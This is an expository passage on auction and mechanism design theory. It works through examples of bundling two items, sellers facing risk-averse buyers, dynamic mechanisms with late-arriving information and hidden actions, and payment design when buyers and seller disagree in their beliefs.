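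The positive virtual values add up to a revenue limit of (4 + 2.5 + 2.5)/4 = 2.25. Allocating by virtual value gives both items to everyone except (1, 1), as does a price of 3 for the pair. That price earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, so it is optimal. Selling the items separately earns 2.

The table also shows why the seller can't treat each item separately. When an item is sold by itself, a value of 1 has a virtual value of 0, because selling to that buyer lets the equally common buyer who values it at 2 keep 1 more. For the item worth 1 to have a virtual value of 0 in both mixed types, (2, 2) would have to send probability 1/4 to each, but it has only 1/4 in total. The item's virtual value is therefore 0.5 if the buyer values the other item at 2 and −0.5 if the buyer values it at 1.

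Mertzanidis and Terzoglou used this method to find exact optimal mechanisms for several bidders when every value is either low or high. With identical bidders and any number of identical items, one flow works for any number of bidders. The same is true with two identical items and bidders who differ. With identical bidders and two different items, the optimal flow takes seven forms, depending on the probabilities and the number of bidders. They don't expect a formula for many different items, because finding the optimal mechanism in that case is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, even for a single buyer. But if every item is valuable enough compared with the uncertainty about its value, the seller should sell a single buyer the whole collection at one price.

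The best dominant-strategy mechanism can also earn less than the best Bayesian one. Zuo proves that when all values are independent draws from the same distribution, the two earn the same revenue only if selling the items separately is optimal.

### Buyers who dislike risk

A risk-averse buyer cares about the spread of the payments as well as their average, and the seller can use this.

In the earlier example, the buyer's value is 10 or 16. Suppose the seller offers a one-in-two chance of the object, with a payment of 10 only if the buyer gets it. The low type gains nothing either way and so bears no risk. The high type would gain 6 or 0 from this offer. A risk-neutral high type values that gamble at 3, so the seller can charge 13 for certain delivery, as before. Now suppose a gain of x gives the buyer utility √x. The gamble's expected utility is √6/2, the same as from a certain gain of 1.5,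 so the seller can charge 14.5 for certain delivery. Each type's chance of getting the object and the low type's average payment are unchanged, but the high type's rent has halved from 3 to 1.5.

An envelope formula still holds if we measure the rent in utility. As a bidder's type rises, the rent grows at a rate equal to the chance of winning times the marginal utility of money after a win. For example, take a first-price auction with two bidders whose types are uniform on [0, 1] and who get utility √x from a gain of x. A bidder of type v bids 2v/3 and expects a utility of v√(v/3). The slope of this expression is v times the marginal utility of a gain of v/3, as the formula requires. But the marginal utility depends on what the winner pays, so we can't find the rent until we know the payment.

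Maskin and Riley worked out the general theory of optimal auctions for risk-averse bidders in 1984, but these auctions remain hard to describe explicitly. *Optimal Auctions with Convex Perceived Payments* (Greenwald, Oyakawa and Syrgkanis, 2018) studies a more tractable case in which a payment p costs the bidder p². Its main example is a government that divides a fixed budget among power companies in return for renewable energy, where each extra unit of energy costs more to produce than the last.

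The private number still multiplies only the allocation, so the chance of winning (here a share of the budget) cannot fall as that number rises, and the payment identity holds for the *perceived* payment p². But the seller collects p, and the average of p² does not determine the average of p. Suppose a company would accept a perceived payment of 1 for the whole budget. Giving it the whole budget half the time brings in 0.5 on average. Giving it half the budget every time has the same average perceived payment, 0.5, but brings in √0.5, or about 0.71.

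Expected revenue therefore no longer equals expected virtual surplus, and the seller gains by spreading the budget across companies. Greenwald and colleagues find good approximate rules that allocate in proportion to values or virtual values. Requiring dominant strategies also reduces the seller's revenue here. If truthfulness only has to hold on average, the seller can charge each type the same amount whatever the rivals report. Dominant strategies generally require payments that vary with those reports, which lowers the average of p.

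### Information that arrives later

In the basic model, a buyer knows their value before dealing with the seller. Suppose instead that the value is uniform on [0, 1] and the buyer learns it only after signing a contract. The seller can charge 1/2 up front and then hand over the object at no further charge. At signing, every buyer expects the object to be worth 1/2, so they accept, and the seller takes the whole expected surplus. If the seller waits until the buyer knows the value, the best price earns only 1/4 on average. The buyer earns no rent from what they learn after signing, because they had no private information when they agreed to the fee. The seller must be able to enforce the contract, since a buyer whose value turns out to be 0.1 loses 0.4.

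Most cases lie in between. Let a buyer who wants one unit today and one tomorrow have a value v₁ today and v₂ = ρv₁ + ε tomorrow, where ε is independent noise. If v₁ is higher by one unit, tomorrow's value is higher by ρ units for the same noise. Pavan, Segal and Toikka showed in 2014 how to build a general theory of dynamic mechanisms on this number, the *impulse response* of a later type to the first one. In the example, and ignoring discounting, the buyer's rent at signing grows with v₁ at the rate

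Q₁(v₁) + ρE[Q₂],

and the virtual value tomorrow is v₂ − ρ(1 − F(v₁))/f(v₁). With ρ = 1/2 and v₁ uniform on [0, 1], a buyer who starts at 0.4 should get tomorrow's unit if v₂ is above 0.3, while one who starts at 0.8 should get it if v₂ is above 0.1. The seller can offer a menu in which a larger fee today buys a lower price tomorrow. The distortion shrinks in later periods if ρ is below 1, because the first type then has less and less to do with the current one.

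Truthfulness also becomes harder to check, because a lie today changes the terms the buyer will face later. Monotonicity in each period is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition only has to hold on average, and it compares how much a slightly higher type would gain over the whole future after an honest report and after a false one.

In Tian's model, participants can affect what information arrives by taking actions the designer can't observe. The designer's expected payoff still equals total surplus minus rents, where the rents come from the slope of each participant's value in their initial type. This holds even when initial types are correlated, but the slope must then include the type's effect on expected payments, as in Myerson's example.

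Hidden actions cause a loss that no virtual value can represent. In one of Tian's examples, an agent can make an effort that improves the accuracy of a forecast about the next period. The forecast is favourable half the time regardless of effort, and the designer sees nothing else that depends on effort, so no payment can reward it and the agent makes none. The contract that maximises virtual surplus would require effort, so the designer can't use it. The combined loss from private information and hidden action also isn't the sum of the two separate losses. Hidden action can prevent an activity that would have created large rents, which offsets part of the loss from hidden action, or it can push people towards activities with larger rents.

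Revenue equivalence can also fail here, because two auctions meant to produce the same allocation can give bidders different reasons to investigate the object and so earn different amounts. In the standard theory, a second-price auction earns at least as much as a first-price one when bidders' information is fixed but related. Tian gives a case with costly investigation in which the first-price auction earns more.

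### When buyers and seller hold different beliefs

Under a common prior, a rent of 1 paid in an event with probability 1/2 is worth 0.5 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.5 in expectation. If the two disagree about the probability, the rent's expected value to the buyer differs from its expected cost to the seller, so it matters in which events the seller pays it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement*, work out which events to choose.

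Suppose two bidders have independent values of 10 or 16, equally likely, and the higher value wins. Each bidder overestimates how similar others are and thinks the rival has the same value with probability 3/4. The seller knows the true probability is 1/2. Lu and Zhang require that a truthful bidder never lose from the auction, whatever the rival reports. Otherwise the seller could gain without limit by offering bets on the rival's value. For example, a bidder with value 10 would accept a bet that costs 3 if the rival has value 16 and pays 1 if not, because it looks fair to them. The seller would expect to gain 1 from this bet, or 1,000 if the stakes were a thousand times larger.

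A bidder with value 16 who reports 10 believes the probability of winning is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so expects to gain 0.75. The seller must therefore leave an honest high bidder a rent that the bidder expects to be worth 0.75, and can do so in two ways.

| The seller leaves the rent when the rival reports | Size of the rent | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 |

With correct beliefs, the rent would cost the seller 1.5. Because the bidder overestimates the chance of meeting another high bidder, the seller pays the rent only in that case, and total expected revenue rises from 13 to 14 out of a surplus of 14.5. A winner with value 16 pays the full 16 against a low rival and 14 against a high one, whereas in a second-price auction the winner pays more against a high rival.

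The cheapest event in which to pay one type's rent may also tempt other types to lie. In an example with values of 30, 20 and 10, a bidder with value 30 also thinks the event in which a bidder with value 20 most overrates their chances is fairly likely. Paying the rent there would tempt the higher type to understate their value. The best rule pays the rent in an event that costs the seller more but is less attractive to the higher type. Always using the cheapest event instead raises the total cost of rents by 6.9%. Lu and Zhang prove that the seller can safely pay a type's whole rent in one event, however large the rent, if and only if that event is both the cheapest for that type and the least attractive to all the others.

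The seller doesn't always gain from disagreement. If each of two types overestimates the chance of meeting the other type, the seller can pay the rent most cheaply when the rival has a low value. But a high bidder who poses as low can win only in that same event, so the bidder overestimates the gain from lying by the same factor as the rent. The two effects cancel, and the seller pays the same rent as with correct beliefs.

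Lu and Zhang used 1,000 eBay auctions of collectors' coin sets to set a realistic scale for the values. With four bidders who report only which of ten equally likely ranges their value falls in, their rule earns $20.91, while a second-price auction earns $16.84. With only two ranges, their rule earns $3.80 less than the second-price auction, because the coarse reports often give the object to the wrong bidder. A first-price auction also earns more when bidders expect close competition. Under a second model of beliefs, the first-price auction earns more than every truthful rule with ten equally likely ranges and no payments to bidders, but slightly less, by at least $0.40, than a rule with ten ranges of equal width in dollars.

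The rules depend on how far bidders misjudge each other, which the data did not measure. In the example with values of 10 and 16, a bidder with a value of 16 and correct beliefs would expect 0.5 from reporting 16 and 1.5 from reporting 10, so the payments that earned the seller an extra 1 would no longer produce honest reports.
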